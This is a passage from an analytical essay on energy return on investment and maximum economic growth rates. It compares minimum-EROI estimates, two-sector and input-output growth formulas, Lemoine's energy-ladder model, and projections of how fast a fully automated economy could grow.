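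Estimates by Aramendia and colleagues cast some doubt on this account. Dividing their useful-stage returns for fossil fuels by their final-stage returns implies that average device efficiency rose from about 30 percent in 1971 to 41 percent in 2020. Part of the disagreement may come from heating. A better boiler saves a lot of energy but adds little exergy, because the heat in a warm room can do almost no work.

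### Comparing a minimum with an actual return

Most proposed minimums apply to primary energy, while estimates for solar and wind power usually apply to delivered electricity. The earlier worked example of the world's fossil fuels gives a rough conversion between the two. In that example, 300 units of energy were extracted, 216 were delivered, and 26 were spent on refining, power stations and delivery. The table uses the same numbers and changes only the energy spent on extraction.

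| Return at the primary stage | Where the figure comes from | Equivalent at the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Hall and colleagues, for oil | 1.7 |
| 5 | Hall and colleagues, without a calculation | 2.5 |
| 11 | Fizaine and Court | 4.1 |
| 14 | Hall and colleagues, for growth | 4.6 |
| 20 | Lambert and colleagues | 5.3 |
| 30 | Actual return in the example | 6 |

The conversion is only approximate for 11 and 20, because they come from prices. Still, it shows that rejecting a solar panel with a return of 10 for falling short of a minimum of 11 would be misleading, because the equivalent minimum at the stage where the panel delivers its electricity is about 4. *Energy Mix Constraints Imposed by Minimum EROI for Societal Sustainability* (2025) uses a minimum return to rule out certain mixes of power plants, and any such use requires converting the minimum first.

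National data support the same conclusion. Court and Fizaine cite estimates that China's final-stage return fell from 11 in 1987 to 5.3 in 2012, when its economy was still growing by almost 8 percent a year. Britain's fell from 13.8 in 2000 to 5.6 in 2012. Court and Fizaine conclude that the minimum for a modern society must be below 5 at the final stage, but that nobody can say how far below. At the useful stage, Portugal's return averaged only about 3 between 1960 and 2014, while the country became several times richer.

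### Minimums for people and for machines

The lowest energy return people could live with depends on how much they consume. In the energy budget for 2018, the energy sector used 44.7 EJ and net investment used 10.2 EJ. If the energy used for net investment had all gone to the energy sector instead, the return could have fallen from 9.4 to 7.7 before anyone had to consume less. If people had also halved their consumption, including what they use at home and in their cars, the return could have fallen to about 2.5.

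The world could also have produced more energy. At a return of 5, it would have needed 12 percent more gross output to keep both consumption and investment at their actual levels, which is about seven years of growth at the 2023 rate. The larger energy sector would have needed more workers and equipment, which would have been expensive, but a return of 5 would not have made growth impossible.

In a fully automated economy, growth would not depend on people's consumption in the same way, because the machines would need electricity, repairs and replacements but not schools, hospitals or holidays. The HDI thresholds would therefore not affect whether the machines could multiply, although they might still matter to the people living alongside them. In Brandt's model, machines would replace the labour sector, and the free share of output would rise or fall depending on whether their upkeep took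 less or more than the workers' food, goods and energy.

Price-based minimums would change too, because Court and Fizaine's method counts the energy embodied in what the industry's workers buy. If wages were a quarter of the industry's costs, removing them would raise a return from 11 to about 15 without any change in the wells. The power and spare parts for the machines that replaced the workers would lower it again, perhaps to below 11.

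The 11 percent spending limit is even harder to apply to a machine economy that reinvests its output. The limit partly reflects households cutting other purchases when fuel becomes expensive, and such an economy would not rely on household demand. Expensive energy would still slow its growth by diverting machines and materials into the energy sector.

A high energy return would also be more useful to a machine economy than to people. Lambert and colleagues found that well-being stops improving above a return of about 20, but machines could use any additional surplus to make more machines. The return at which their growth would stop depends on their upkeep rather than on living standards.

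A low annual return also would not necessarily signal trouble. The return of 1.7 at the start of this section comes from rapid expansion and would rise once the expansion stopped.

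## How energy return enters the maximum growth rate

If the world economy of 2018 had reinvested everything that production did not use up, it could have grown by about 24 percent a year instead of the actual 2.3 percent. A lower energy return would have reduced that maximum by an amount that depends on why the return was low. At an energy return of 2, the maximum would have been 23 percent if the energy sector burned more of its own output, but about zero if it needed far more equipment.

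These figures are new calculations based on the parameters of the two-sector world model by Dupont and colleagues, who did not calculate a maximum growth rate.

### From actual growth to the maximum

An economy grows when it builds equipment, including buildings, faster than its existing equipment wears out. In the model,

growth rate = *s*/*v* − *d*

where *s* is the savings rate (the share of GDP that goes into investment), *v* the value of the equipment needed for each dollar of annual GDP, and *d* the share of equipment that wears out each year. In 2018 the world invested 25.12 percent of its GDP, had $3.45 of equipment per dollar of GDP and lost 4.94 percent of its equipment to wear. Dividing 0.2512 by 3.45 gives 7.28 percent, and subtracting 4.94 leaves growth of 2.3 percent. This is not a test of the model, because Dupont and colleagues worked out the 3.45 from the observed growth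 rate.

With a savings rate of 100 percent, the same formula gives 1/3.45 − 0.049, or 24 percent a year, which would double the economy in about three years. This assumes that people consume nothing and that labour is free, with machines that cost nothing to build or run doing all the work. Full automation would come closest to these conditions. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then make more machines.

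The 3.45 is a length of time in years. Equipment worth $3.45 produces $1 of GDP a year, so it takes 3.45 years to produce its own value. Energy return has no unit of time, so it can affect growth only by changing how much equipment and material the economy needs.

### Separating energy from everything else

Finding the effect of the energy return requires a formula that separates the energy sector from the sector that makes all other goods. The table lists the parameters for 2018, in 2010 dollars.

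| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *xf* | Materials, parts and services used up per dollar of goods produced | $0.474 |
| *xe* | Materials, parts and services used up per gigajoule of energy produced | $3.31 |
| *vf* | Equipment needed to produce a dollar of goods a year | $1.72 |
| *ve* | Equipment needed to produce a gigajoule a year | $39.1 |
| *qf* | Energy used per dollar of goods produced | 0.00172 GJ |
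| *qe* | Share of gross energy output that the energy sector uses itself | 0.098 |
| *d* | Share of equipment that wears out each year | 0.049 |

Consider an economy that makes one dollar of goods a year. Making them takes *qf* gigajoules. The energy sector has to produce more than that, because it uses some of its output itself, so its gross output is

*r* = *qf*/(1 − *qe*)

which comes to 0.00191 gigajoules. From the dollar of goods, the economy must subtract the 47.4 cents that goods producers use up and the 0.6 cents that the energy sector uses up (*xe* × *r*). That leaves 52.0 cents for investment. The equipment behind this output is worth $1.72 in the goods sector and 7.5 cents in the energy sector (*ve* × *r*), or $1.79 in total.

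If all 52.0 cents go into equipment, the stock expands by 52.0/179, or 29 percent, before wear. The maximum growth rate is therefore

*g* = (1 − *xf* − *xe* × *r*)/(*vf* + *ve* × *r*) − *d*

which gives 24 percent, as before.

Fagnart and Germain, in *Limites énergétiques à la croissance économique*, use nearly the same equations and also leave out labour. Both versions are special cases of a general equation by the economist Wassily Leontief, which Kogelschatz, in *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*, writes as

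(*I* − *A* − *γB*)*x* = 0

Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *A* what each industry uses up, *B* the equipment it needs, and *γ* the growth rate (*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves *x* unchanged). Each industry's output must exactly cover what production uses up and what expansion needs. According to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that some combination of techniques, prices and proportions between industries maximizes this uniform growth rate. The two-sector model offers only one technique per sector, so only the proportion between energy and goods, *r*, has to be found.

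Energy has little effect on the maximum growth rate in this economy because the energy sector has only 4 percent of the equipment. The maximum would rise only from 24 to 26 percent if energy were free, while it would rise to 31 percent if the goods sector needed a fifth less equipment.

### The effect of a lower return

The model's energy return depends on the same parameters:

energy return = 1/(*qe* + *qf* × (*xe* + 0.04 × *ve*))

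The 0.04 is the share of the energy sector's equipment that wears out each year, since Dupont and colleagues assume the equipment lasts 25 years. The energy return can therefore fall because the sector uses more of its own energy, buys more materials or needs more equipment. The table compares the 2018 system with one that uses five times as much of its own energy and one that needs ten times as much equipment.

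| | System of 2018 | More own use | Ten times the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of energy the sector uses itself | 9.8% | 49% | 9.8% |
| Equipment per gigajoule a year | $39.1 | $39.1 | $391 |
| Energy return | 9.4 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Goods left to invest, per dollar produced | 52.0 cents | 51.5 cents | 52.0 cents |
| Equipment needed per dollar of goods a year | $1.79 | $1.85 | $2.47 |
| Maximum growth rate | 24% | 23% | 16% |

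An energy sector that uses half its own output has to produce 77 percent more, so its equipment rises from 7.5 to 13 cents per dollar of goods. This increase hardly matters next to the $1.72 of equipment in the goods sector. The calculation assumes that the extra energy takes no more equipment per gigajoule than before.

Ten times as much equipment lowers the maximum growth rate far more, although the energy return falls only to 7.7. The return includes only the 4 percent of equipment that wears out each year, or about $16 per gigajoule. A growing economy has to build all $391 of equipment before it gets an extra gigajoule a year.

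The contrast holds even when the returns are equal. If the energy sector instead bought about five times as many materials and services, its return would also be 7.7, but the maximum growth rate would be 23 percent. Materials are used up as the sector produces energy, so they don't tie up years of earlier output as equipment does.

An annual return that counted all construction in the year it took place would reflect some of this. At the maximum growth rate, it would be 8.1 for the 2018 system and 4.1 for the system with ten times the equipment. But this return partly depends on the growth rate, so it is awkward to use for predicting growth.

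### The return at which growth stops

If only the energy sector's own use of energy changes, the maximum growth rate reaches zero when the sector uses 98 percent of its output, at a return of about 1.01. At lower returns, the economy can't replace its worn-out equipment.

If only the energy sector's equipment needs change, growth stops when they reach about 120 times their 2018 level, at an energy return of about 2. Both the return and the growth rate are calculated with wear of 4.9 percent a year. At that point, the energy sector uses 10 percent of all energy directly and another 40 percent in the form of equipment and materials. The goods sector needs the other half just to keep running. Growth also stops at a return of about 2 if the energy sector needs about 70 times as many materials as in 2018 and no extra equipment.

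Growth therefore stops exactly when the net energy ratio, the share of energy left after meeting the whole economy's running and replacement needs, falls to zero. Both stopping points are below every minimum return researchers have proposed for human societies, as expected for an economy in which nobody consumes anything.

Bountiful Energy's blog post *The Effect of Declining EROI on Industralized Countries* (2018) states that any return above 1 lets a country expand its energy supply exponentially. This is almost exactly right if the return falls because the energy sector uses more of its own output. If it falls because energy production needs more goods, the economy can shrink even at a return of 1.5, because the rest of the economy can't spare enough goods to build and supply the energy sector.

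### Why others expect a larger effect

Fagnart and Germain (2016) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Net energy ratio, EROEI and the macroeconomy*. They find that a lower net energy ratio raises the amount of equipment needed per dollar of output, which slows growth at a given savings rate. This is consistent with the formula, but an economy that saves a quarter of its output is much more vulnerable to a lower ratio than one that saves everything.

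Multiplying the first term of the formula by the savings rate of 2018 shows how much more vulnerable:

| Energy system | Growth with 25% savings | Savings rate needed for 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| System of 2018 | 2.3% | 25% |
| More own use | 2.0% | 26% |
| Ten times the equipment | 0.4% | 35% |

With ten times the equipment, an economy that saves a quarter of its output almost stops growing, because replacement takes nearly all its investment. If households also kept using as much energy directly as they did in 2018, growth would stop completely. The same tenfold increase in equipment lowers the maximum growth rate by only a third. Kogelschatz finds more generally that consumption has an extreme effect on how sensitive growth is to changes or errors in the input data.

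People could respond by saving more. In *Feasibility and Economic Impacts of the Energy Transition*, which also uses a two-sector model, the savings rate rises as renewables replace fossil fuels. Output keeps growing, but consumption has nearly stopped growing by the end. A machine economy that already reinvested nearly everything could not save enough extra to make up the loss, though it would also have less need to.

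Fagnart, Germain and Peeters (2020), in *Can the Energy Transition Be Smooth?*, derive an equation that seems to give the return a much larger role. In their model, energy supply grows from one period to the next by the factor

growth factor = share of output invested in energy × energy return

At a return of 10, investing 10 percent of output in the energy sector keeps supply constant, and investing 20 percent doubles it. At a return of 5, it takes 20 percent to keep supply constant and 40 percent to double it.

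The two approaches are compatible because they define the return differently. Fagnart and colleagues count only the energy embodied in the energy sector's equipment, and measure output after the sector's own use. If the sector burns more of its own fuel, their return therefore does not fall unless the sector also needs more equipment for each unit of energy it delivers. When it does need more equipment per unit, both their return and the maximum growth rate in the two-sector formula fall.

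The equation gives growth per period, so the annual rate also depends on how long a period lasts. Each period in the model's simulations lasts 16 years, after which all equipment has worn out. Doubling the energy supply in one period therefore means growth of 4.4 percent a year. If equipment took effect and wore out in one year instead, the same return and share of investment would double the supply every year.

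In the main simulation, output eventually falls by a quarter from its peak as fossil fuels run down. This result depends on the assumptions that the flow of renewable energy is fixed and becomes more expensive to capture as producers use more of it, and that energy technology never improves. The decline is therefore a forecast about scarce resources, and a low energy return alone would not produce it.

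### The same return with different timing

A higher energy return can come with a lower maximum growth rate, as with solar power. At the average cost and output cited earlier for 2018, a solar farm cost about $245 per gigajoule of annual output, six times the equipment cost of the 2018 energy system (ignoring inflation since 2010). Using $245 in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the maximum growth rate from 24 to 19 percent.

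The true maximum is probably lower, because solar panels embody more energy per dollar than the average product. The model's average of 1.7 megajoules per dollar implies an energy payback time of five months, but recent estimates range from one to two and a half years. Adding the missing energy lowers the maximum to between 15 and 18 percent. Yet over 25 years the panels return 10 to 25 times the energy put into them, more than the 9.4 times returned by the system they would replace. Cheaper panels would raise the maximum, as would electric motors that need less energy for the same work, but storage would lower it.

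Timing also affects how long an economy takes to speed up. Bountiful Energy's *EROI and Economic Growth* (2018) simulates a society that gets all its energy from solar panels with an energy return of 10 and a life of 25 years. The society at first only replaces old panels, then tries to raise its growth from zero to 4 percent a year without ever giving up more than 3 percent of its net energy. It puts all the energy it doesn't need to stay within that limit into new panels and reaches its target after six years.

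Those six years depend on the panels' lifetime as well as their energy return. If the panels in the same program last 10 years but still return 10 times their energy input, the wait falls to two years. Each panel then returns its energy input in one year instead of two and a half, so the first extra panels start supplying energy to build more panels sooner.

A second simulation on the blog lowers the energy return from 50 to 6 over about 37 years in a country trying to keep its net energy constant. The country only needs to expand gross output by 0.7 percent a year, and it gives up less than 1 percent of its net energy for about two years. But the energy payback time rises from six months to about four years. If the country put all its energy into new panels, its maximum growth rate would fall from about 200 percent a year to about 25 percent. A decline that barely affects a stable society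 could therefore severely slow an economy trying to grow as fast as possible.

### What the two-sector formula leaves out

The formula assumes that techniques do not change. Better machines would raise the maximum growth rate, and poorer ores or less windy sites would lower it. The formula also does not show how long an economy could sustain that rate. Fagnart and Germain argue that growth must eventually end because both the energy supply and the efficiency of its use have physical limits. A maximum growth rate of 24 percent is consistent with their argument, but an economy growing that fast would reach any such limit much sooner.

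Free labour is another generous assumption. If the machines' spare parts and replacements took 10 cents from every dollar of goods, the maximum growth rate would fall by almost 6 percentage points, to about 18 percent. Powering the machines would lower it less, to 23 percent, if they used as much energy as households used directly in 2018.

Using only two sectors makes the model's maximum growth rate too low. The goods sector combines steelworks with offices, shops and houses, and an economy designed for growth would build few of the latter. If a third of the sector's equipment were housing that machines didn't need, the maximum would be 38 percent a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which covers 398 American industries, gets 61 percent a year with free labour and current working hours. Repeating the calculation with 45 industries gives 54 percent, and Binder attributes the difference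 to averaging fast-reproducing industries together with slow ones.

In the formula, new equipment starts working immediately, but real factories and power plants take months or years to build. To account for this, Binder multiplies the equipment requirement by e^(*gT*), where *T* is the delay in years. An economy loses more output to idle, unfinished equipment when the delay is longer or growth is faster. In the two-sector model, a one-year delay for all equipment lowers the maximum growth rate from 24 to 19 percent, and a two-year delay lowers it to 16 percent. The one-year delay lowers the maximum about four times as much as the fall in return from 9.4 to 2 through higher own use. These estimates slightly overstate the loss, because the measured cost of equipment already includes some interest paid during construction.

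## Economic models in which reinvested energy can drive growth

The two-sector formula keeps techniques fixed, so a dollar of goods always takes the same energy, materials and equipment. Most economic growth models instead let producers replace one input with another, for example by using more energy and fewer workers. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, uses a model of this kind to study whether energy alone can make people richer without technical progress. In this model, solar panels can do so if energy or robots can replace the people who make them, but biomass, coal and oil cannot.

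The economy in the model makes goods from labour (*L*), equipment (*K*) and energy (*E*):

goods = *L*^0.7 × *K*^0.25 × *E*^0.05

Each exponent is its input's share of the value of output. Energy's share is 5 percent, so 10 percent more energy raises output by about half a percent. In the simulations, people invest a quarter of output in new equipment, and the population grows by 1 percent a year.

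### Four kinds of energy resource

Lemoine sorts energy resources by what it takes to get more energy out of them.

| Resource | Inputs | Output per person in the long run, without technical progress |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass | Labour and equipment on a fixed area of land | Shrinks |
| Coal | Labour, equipment and energy to open mines, then more labour and equipment to work them | Stays constant |
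| Oil and gas | Labour, equipment and energy to drill wells, then nothing | Stays constant or shrinks |
| Solar | Labour, equipment and energy to make panels, then nothing | Stays constant, shrinks or grows |

In a biomass economy, a growing population has to share the same land, so energy per person falls unless techniques improve. With the shares above, the decline would lower output per person by less than 0.07 percent a year. The loss would have been larger before industrialization, when food, fodder and firewood made up a much larger share of the economy.

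Coal removes this limit as long as there are enough places to dig. Twice as many people with twice as much equipment can open and work twice as many mines, so the energy supply can grow as fast as the population. It can't grow faster for long, because giving each worker more equipment and energy raises output by less and less. But with coal, any technical progress, however slow, makes people richer.

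Once an oil well is drilled, the oil flows under its own pressure and extra workers can't speed it up. If wells yield too little and producers can't drill with less energy, the economy lacks the energy to replace old wells. In Lemoine's simulation of this case, output per person falls by 0.03 percent a year while large deposits remain untapped. Output also falls, by about 0.3 percent a year, in a simulation where wells are very productive and energy easily replaces labour. Energy is then so plentiful that companies drill faster than they find new deposits.

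Solar panels, like oil wells, need nearly all their inputs at the start. But panels are made in factories, so there are no deposits to run out. Lemoine treats sunny sites as practically unlimited for a long time.

### A different definition of energy return

Lemoine defines the energy return as

energy return = (*I* + Δ*E*)/*I*

where *I* is the energy that goes into making panels, drilling wells or opening mines in a year, and Δ*E* is the resulting change in the economy's yearly energy supply. The ordinary annual return divides the whole supply by the energy spent, whereas this one counts only the increase. The 100 solar panels in the earlier example had an ordinary return of 10, but their output stayed the same from year to year, so Lemoine's return would be 1.

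For an economy growing at a steady rate, the two are related by

Lemoine's return = 1 + growth rate × ordinary annual return

The ordinary return here leaves out the energy embodied in the equipment of panel factories and drilling companies. A solar industry with a payback time of two and a half years that grows by 4 percent a year has an ordinary annual return of 6.3, as calculated earlier. Lemoine's return is then 1.25, but it depends on the unit of time. Monthly growth is about a twelfth of yearly growth, so Lemoine's return for the same industry would be 1.02 if measured in months.

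Lemoine proves that if energy supply keeps pace with the population, the return must exceed one plus the population growth rate, or 1.01 in the simulations. If energy per person also grows, the threshold rises by that growth rate. By the formula above, this requirement amounts to an ordinary annual return above 1, meaning the economy has some energy left after making its panels. The threshold of 1.01 is therefore not comparable with the minimums of 3 to 20 that other researchers have proposed for societies.

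### Energy return as a result of economic choices

Producers in the model decide how much energy to use in making panels or opening mines, so the energy return depends partly on their choices. When panels improve, energy gets cheaper, and producers use more of it in place of labour and equipment. The better panels raise the return, but the extra energy use lowers it.

Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily energy and the other inputs can replace each other. When the elasticity is below 1, substitution is hard and better panels raise the return, as an engineer would expect. When it is above 1, better panels lower the return. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. With the simulations' other numbers, a solar economy would then spend 37 percent of its energy on making panels, an ordinary return of 2.7, regardless of how much energy each panel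 yielded.

The energy return also depends on how patient people are. The figure of 2.7 is for people who discount the future by 1.5 percent a year. If they discounted it by 5 percent, they would build fewer panels for the future, and the return would rise to 7.3 without any change in the technology.

A low return can therefore mean that energy is cheap and producers use it freely, rather than that the resource is poor. This is probably less of a problem for figures on mining and drilling. Lemoine cites an imprecise estimate of 0.42 for the elasticity in resource extraction, which suggests that physical conditions still strongly influence the return.

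### When panels can supply their own growth

The same elasticity determines what happens to a solar economy. When it is below 1, every panel takes a minimum amount of energy to make, however many workers and machines are used. If panels yield too little energy, replacing old ones and equipping a growing population takes more energy than the economy has, and output per person shrinks. Lemoine interprets worries about a net energy cliff as worries about this outcome.

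If solar panels last 25 years and the population grows by 1 percent a year, about 4.5 percent of all panels have to be new each year. The economy would then run out of energy only if the panels' energy payback time exceeded 22 years. Recent estimates for real panels, excluding storage, are far lower, at one to two and a half years. In Lemoine's simulation of a shrinking solar economy, the assumed productivity implies a payback time of at least 180 years.

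If the elasticity is above 1 and panels yield enough, energy can take over from labour and equipment in panel making. More panels then supply more energy for making panels, and nothing else holds them back. Energy per person grows at a rate of

growth rate = *y* − *w* − *r*

where *y* is the energy that one unit of energy spent on panels yields per year, *w* the share of panel output lost to wear each year and *r* the rate at which people discount the future. Growth is slower when people are less patient, because they use more of the energy now.

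Lemoine simulated this case with an elasticity of 2. Output per person grew by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, and the energy return fell to about 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.01, even as energy became abundant. For that simulation, the formula gives long-run growth in energy per person of 3.4 percent a year (5.4 minus 0.5 for wear and 1.5 for discounting). After 300 years at those rates, each person would have almost 30,000 times as much energy but only about twice as many goods.

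The return is low because the economy puts about 90 percent of its energy into making more panels. The ordinary annual return would be 1.1, which would indicate severe scarcity in a stationary economy. Lemoine therefore warns that the return's distance from the threshold is a poor guide to whether energy is driving growth. In the simulation of a shrinking oil economy, the return starts negative and then rises above 1.01, even though output per person is still falling.

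Energy grows slowly in the simulation because Lemoine set the panels' productivity at twice the threshold instead of matching it to real panels. Their yield of 5.4 percent a year means a payback time of about 19 years. They also take about 140 years to lose half their output, so over their whole lives they return about 11 times the energy put into them. That is similar to the median solar panel in the review that Aramendia and colleagues used, but the energy comes back far too slowly for fast growth. With a payback time of two and a half years, the formula gives energy growth of 38 percent a year and output growth of 2.5 percent.

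That calculation uses today's payback times, which are too short here because they are for panels made with the help of workers and machines. Replacing that help with energy would take more energy per panel, and replacing it entirely is impossible because making panels requires equipment.

Other simulations in the paper, in which output per person stays constant, are meant to match real energy returns but mix up two definitions. Lemoine took an average solar return of 7.75 from Slameršak and colleagues, who use the ordinary ratio, and entered it as a return of the new kind. With energy supply growing by 1 percent a year, that implies an ordinary return of 675, so the simulated economy needs only 0.15 percent of its energy to make panels. Neither the proofs nor the simulations of growing and shrinking economies depend on this number.

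### Panels and robots that build each other

Robots are a more realistic way to take people out of panel making. In another version of the model, robots and energy make both solar panels and more robots. Energy no longer has to replace everything else, and growth is possible even at an elasticity of 1.

Panels and robots have to grow at the same rate. If robots fell behind, the energy available per robot would keep rising, but there would be too few robots to use it to build panels, and energy growth would slow. If energy fell behind, the robots would lack the power to build more robots. Doubling both stocks doubles the number of panels and robots built each year, so growth can continue at a constant rate.

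Growth requires panels to be productive enough to make up for the wear of both panels and robots and for people's impatience. The threshold is lower if robots last longer or are better at building robots. When robots and energy have equal weight in both kinds of production, Lemoine's equations reduce to

(*g* + *r* + *w*)(*g* + *r* + *u*) = *a* × *b*/4

where *g* is the growth rate of energy per person, *r* the discount rate, *w* and *u* the yearly wear of panels and robots, *a* the productivity of panel making (including how much energy a panel yields) and *b* the productivity of robot making. Energy grows only if the right-hand side is larger than (*r* + *w*)(*r* + *u*).

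Suppose panels wear out by 4 percent a year and robots by 10 percent, and the discount rate is 1.5 percent. If *ab*/4 is 0.16, a value chosen only for illustration, energy per person grows by 32 percent a year. Doubling either *a* or *b* raises this to 48 percent. Panels that yield half as much energy can therefore support the same growth if robots are twice as good at making robots, so whether an energy return is high enough for growth always depends on the robots too.

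Lemoine compares the threshold to a condition in Mookherjee and Ray (2017), where robots can sustain growth only if an additional robot produces sufficiently more than one new robot. Economists who study growth through robots have generally ignored the energy that robots need. A scarce energy supply would tend to stop such growth. In Lemoine's model, solar panels prevent this by multiplying along with the robots.

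### Human labour as the brake

Output grows much more slowly than energy because people still make the final goods. The robots in the model build only panels and other robots. Equipment grows as fast as output, since people invest a fixed share of output in it, but the number of workers per person can't grow at all. Using the shares in the production formula,

output growth = 0.25 × output growth + 0.05 × energy growth

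which makes output growth one-fifteenth of energy growth. Even if energy per person grew by 32 percent a year, output per person would grow by only about 2 percent.

Lemoine does not consider what would happen if robots also replaced people in making final goods, but the same equation suggests an answer. If robots did all the work and their number grew as fast as the energy supply, the 0.7 share that now belongs to labour would grow too:

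output growth = 0.25 × output growth + 0.75 × energy growth

Output would then grow as fast as energy, fifteen times faster than before. If robots took over half the work by value, output would grow about half as fast as energy. This is an inference from the model rather than one of its results, and it leaves out the energy needed to run the robots and any shortage of minerals or land.

The production formula may also make it too easy to replace labour with energy, because extra energy always raises output, even when each person already has thousands of times as much energy as today. Fagnart and colleagues object that formulas of this type conflict with physical laws, and cite evidence that the elasticity of substitution between equipment and energy is below 1. If the same held for energy and labour in Lemoine's model, output per person would approach a ceiling however much energy the panels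 supplied. Automating final production would then be even more important for growth.

### Whether coal and oil had to come first

A poor society may be unable to switch to solar even if a solar economy could sustain its own growth. In the May 2025 version of the paper, Lemoine adds a one-time cost per person for switching to a new resource, which covers research, failed attempts and new equipment. This cost is lowest for coal, higher for oil and highest for solar. A biomass economy may therefore produce enough to pay for the switch to coal but not to oil or solar. Coal can then make it rich enough to switch to oil, and oil can make it rich enough to switch to solar, a sequence that the paper's title calls the energy ladder.

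The argument depends on assuming no other technical progress. Lemoine acknowledges that, with steady progress, even a biomass economy could eventually use any of the resources. The December 2025 draft, prepared for the American Economic Association's January 2026 meeting, omits the ladder. It includes a simulation of coal, gas, solar power and climate change instead, but does not yet report results. The theory of the four resources is the same in both versions.

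The starting point also matters in *Rethinking Growth* (2025), which applies a standard growth model to energy. Part of the economy's output becomes new energy supply, and the economy loses part of its existing supply each year. The energy return is the new supply divided by the loss. Above a certain level of energy, the return is greater than 1 and the supply grows, while below that level the supply collapses. Two economies with the same technology can therefore grow or shrink depending on how much energy they start with. Lemoine's thresholds instead concern the productivity of the technology.

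### Why other models find that a lower return slows growth

Fagnart and Germain find that a falling net energy ratio slows growth at a given savings rate. In Lemoine's model, by contrast, a lower energy return can reduce consumption but does not change the long-run growth rate, as long as the return stays above the threshold and people still make the panels.

The results differ mainly because Lemoine's model includes labour and Fagnart and Germain's does not. In Lemoine's model, labour limits production, so extra equipment adds less and less output. Without technical progress, growth per person stops whether the energy return is high or low, though a lower return means that it stops at a lower level of output. Fagnart and Germain let output rise in proportion to equipment. They point out that in an economy with one sector and no energy, this assumption would allow growth to continue forever.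 Anything that raises the amount of equipment needed per dollar of output, including a costlier energy system, then slows growth for as long as the increase lasts.

Fagnart and Germain also find that a falling energy return offsets some of the benefit of technical progress. If the share of energy available for final goods fell from 90 to 80 percent, producers would have to make an eighth more goods from each unit of energy to keep total output the same. They expect the share to fall because they assume renewables return less energy than conventional fossil fuels did, an assumption that the newer estimates for solar and wind power call into question.

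In Fagnart and colleagues' simulation, the economy shrinks as fossil fuels run down. Their model differs from Lemoine's mainly in how much renewable energy is available. They assume a fixed flow, while Lemoine assumes that each new panel is as productive as the last. Lemoine's assumption is reasonable while good sites are plentiful, but an energy supply growing by 38 percent a year would increase 25-fold in a decade and could quickly use up those sites.

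*Long-term endogenous economic growth and energy transitions* (Court, Jouvet and Lantz, 2018) also builds the energy return into a growth model, in which the move from fossil fuels to renewables can slow or reverse growth. Fagnart and colleagues criticize three of its assumptions. The interest rate is set outside the model, so the model can't show whether people would save more as the energy sector needs more equipment. Fossil fuel producers don't look ahead, so they have no reason to save some fuel for when it will be scarcer. Equipment can replace energy without limit, which makes the transition look easier than it would be.

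Lemoine also cites *Modelling energy transition risk* (Jackson and Jackson, 2021) as an example of the fear that giving up fossil fuels would remove the energy surplus behind past growth. The paper examines the effects of a declining energy return. The fear is justified only if renewables have a lower energy return than the fuels they replace, which may be true of systems that need a lot of storage.

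Fagnart and Germain's assumption about labour suits a fully automated economy better. A shortage of workers would no longer stop growth, but each increase in the equipment needed to supply energy would lower the growth rate rather than cause a one-time drop in output.

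## Energy as a limit on a fully automated economy

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's series of calculations from official American data, estimates that a fully automated economy using American production methods could double in about ten and a half months on fossil fuels, or in about a year and a half on solar power with batteries. Energy is one of several limits on growth with fossil fuels, but it becomes the main limit with today's solar panels because they take about a year and a half to produce the electricity needed to build them.

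The growth rates in the series compound continuously. At the fossil-fuel rate of 0.79 a year, the economy doubles every 0.69/0.79 years, or about 10.5 months.

### From purchases to a growth rate

Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. The column for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed tables are for 2017. According to Binder, the entries are in dollars but detailed enough to track the underlying tonnes and kilowatt-hours closely.

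Other official tables show how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each narrow industry the average of its group. Private equipment comes to about $27 trillion, and the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on add another $7 trillion.

Binder applies the condition from the two-sector model to 398 industries and looks for the mix of industries that meets it at the highest growth rate, with nothing left for consumers. Consumer goods drop out of that mix because no factory needs them. Machinery rises from today's 1.1 percent of output to 17.1 percent, and construction from 4.7 percent to 19.5 percent.

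Binder models full automation by replacing each industry's wage bill with purchases of robots and computing. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, so it does the work of about four people. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces the mental work of about 130 people. These purchases lower the maximum growth rate only from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. If robots cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, the rate would be 0.46.

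Running the machines would not take much energy either. A robot draws about 1 kilowatt and a server about 12, which comes to roughly 340 watts for each manual worker they replace. By comparison, the average person in 2018 used about 600 watts directly, at home and for transport. The figure for computing is very uncertain, though, because it relies on Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, for which plausible values span a factor of 10,000. If the work took a hundred times as much computing, the servers alone would draw about 9 kilowatts per worker.

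### Why the maximum is higher than in the two-sector model

The two-sector model of the world economy gave a maximum growth rate of 24 percent a year, or 0.24. The table shows how Binder's data and assumptions lead to higher rates. Each row from the third onwards keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Economy | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World in two sectors, free labour | 0.24 | 2.9 years |
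| United States in 398 industries, free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Factories run around the clock | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| No offices or other equipment that only people need | 1.15 | 7 months |

Most of the first increase comes from the mix of industries, because in the two-sector model houses and shops have to expand in step with steelworks. Little of the gap seems to come from using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 16 rich countries with reliable data, using 45 industries. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France and average 0.54, the same as the American figure at that level of detail.

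The figures for round-the-clock work come from a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency. The answers allow for maintenance and other normal stops. If no machine ever stopped, the rate would rise from 0.79 to 1.26. The calculation assumes that equipment wears out with age rather than use, but assuming wear comes from use would lower the emergency rate by only about 0.025.

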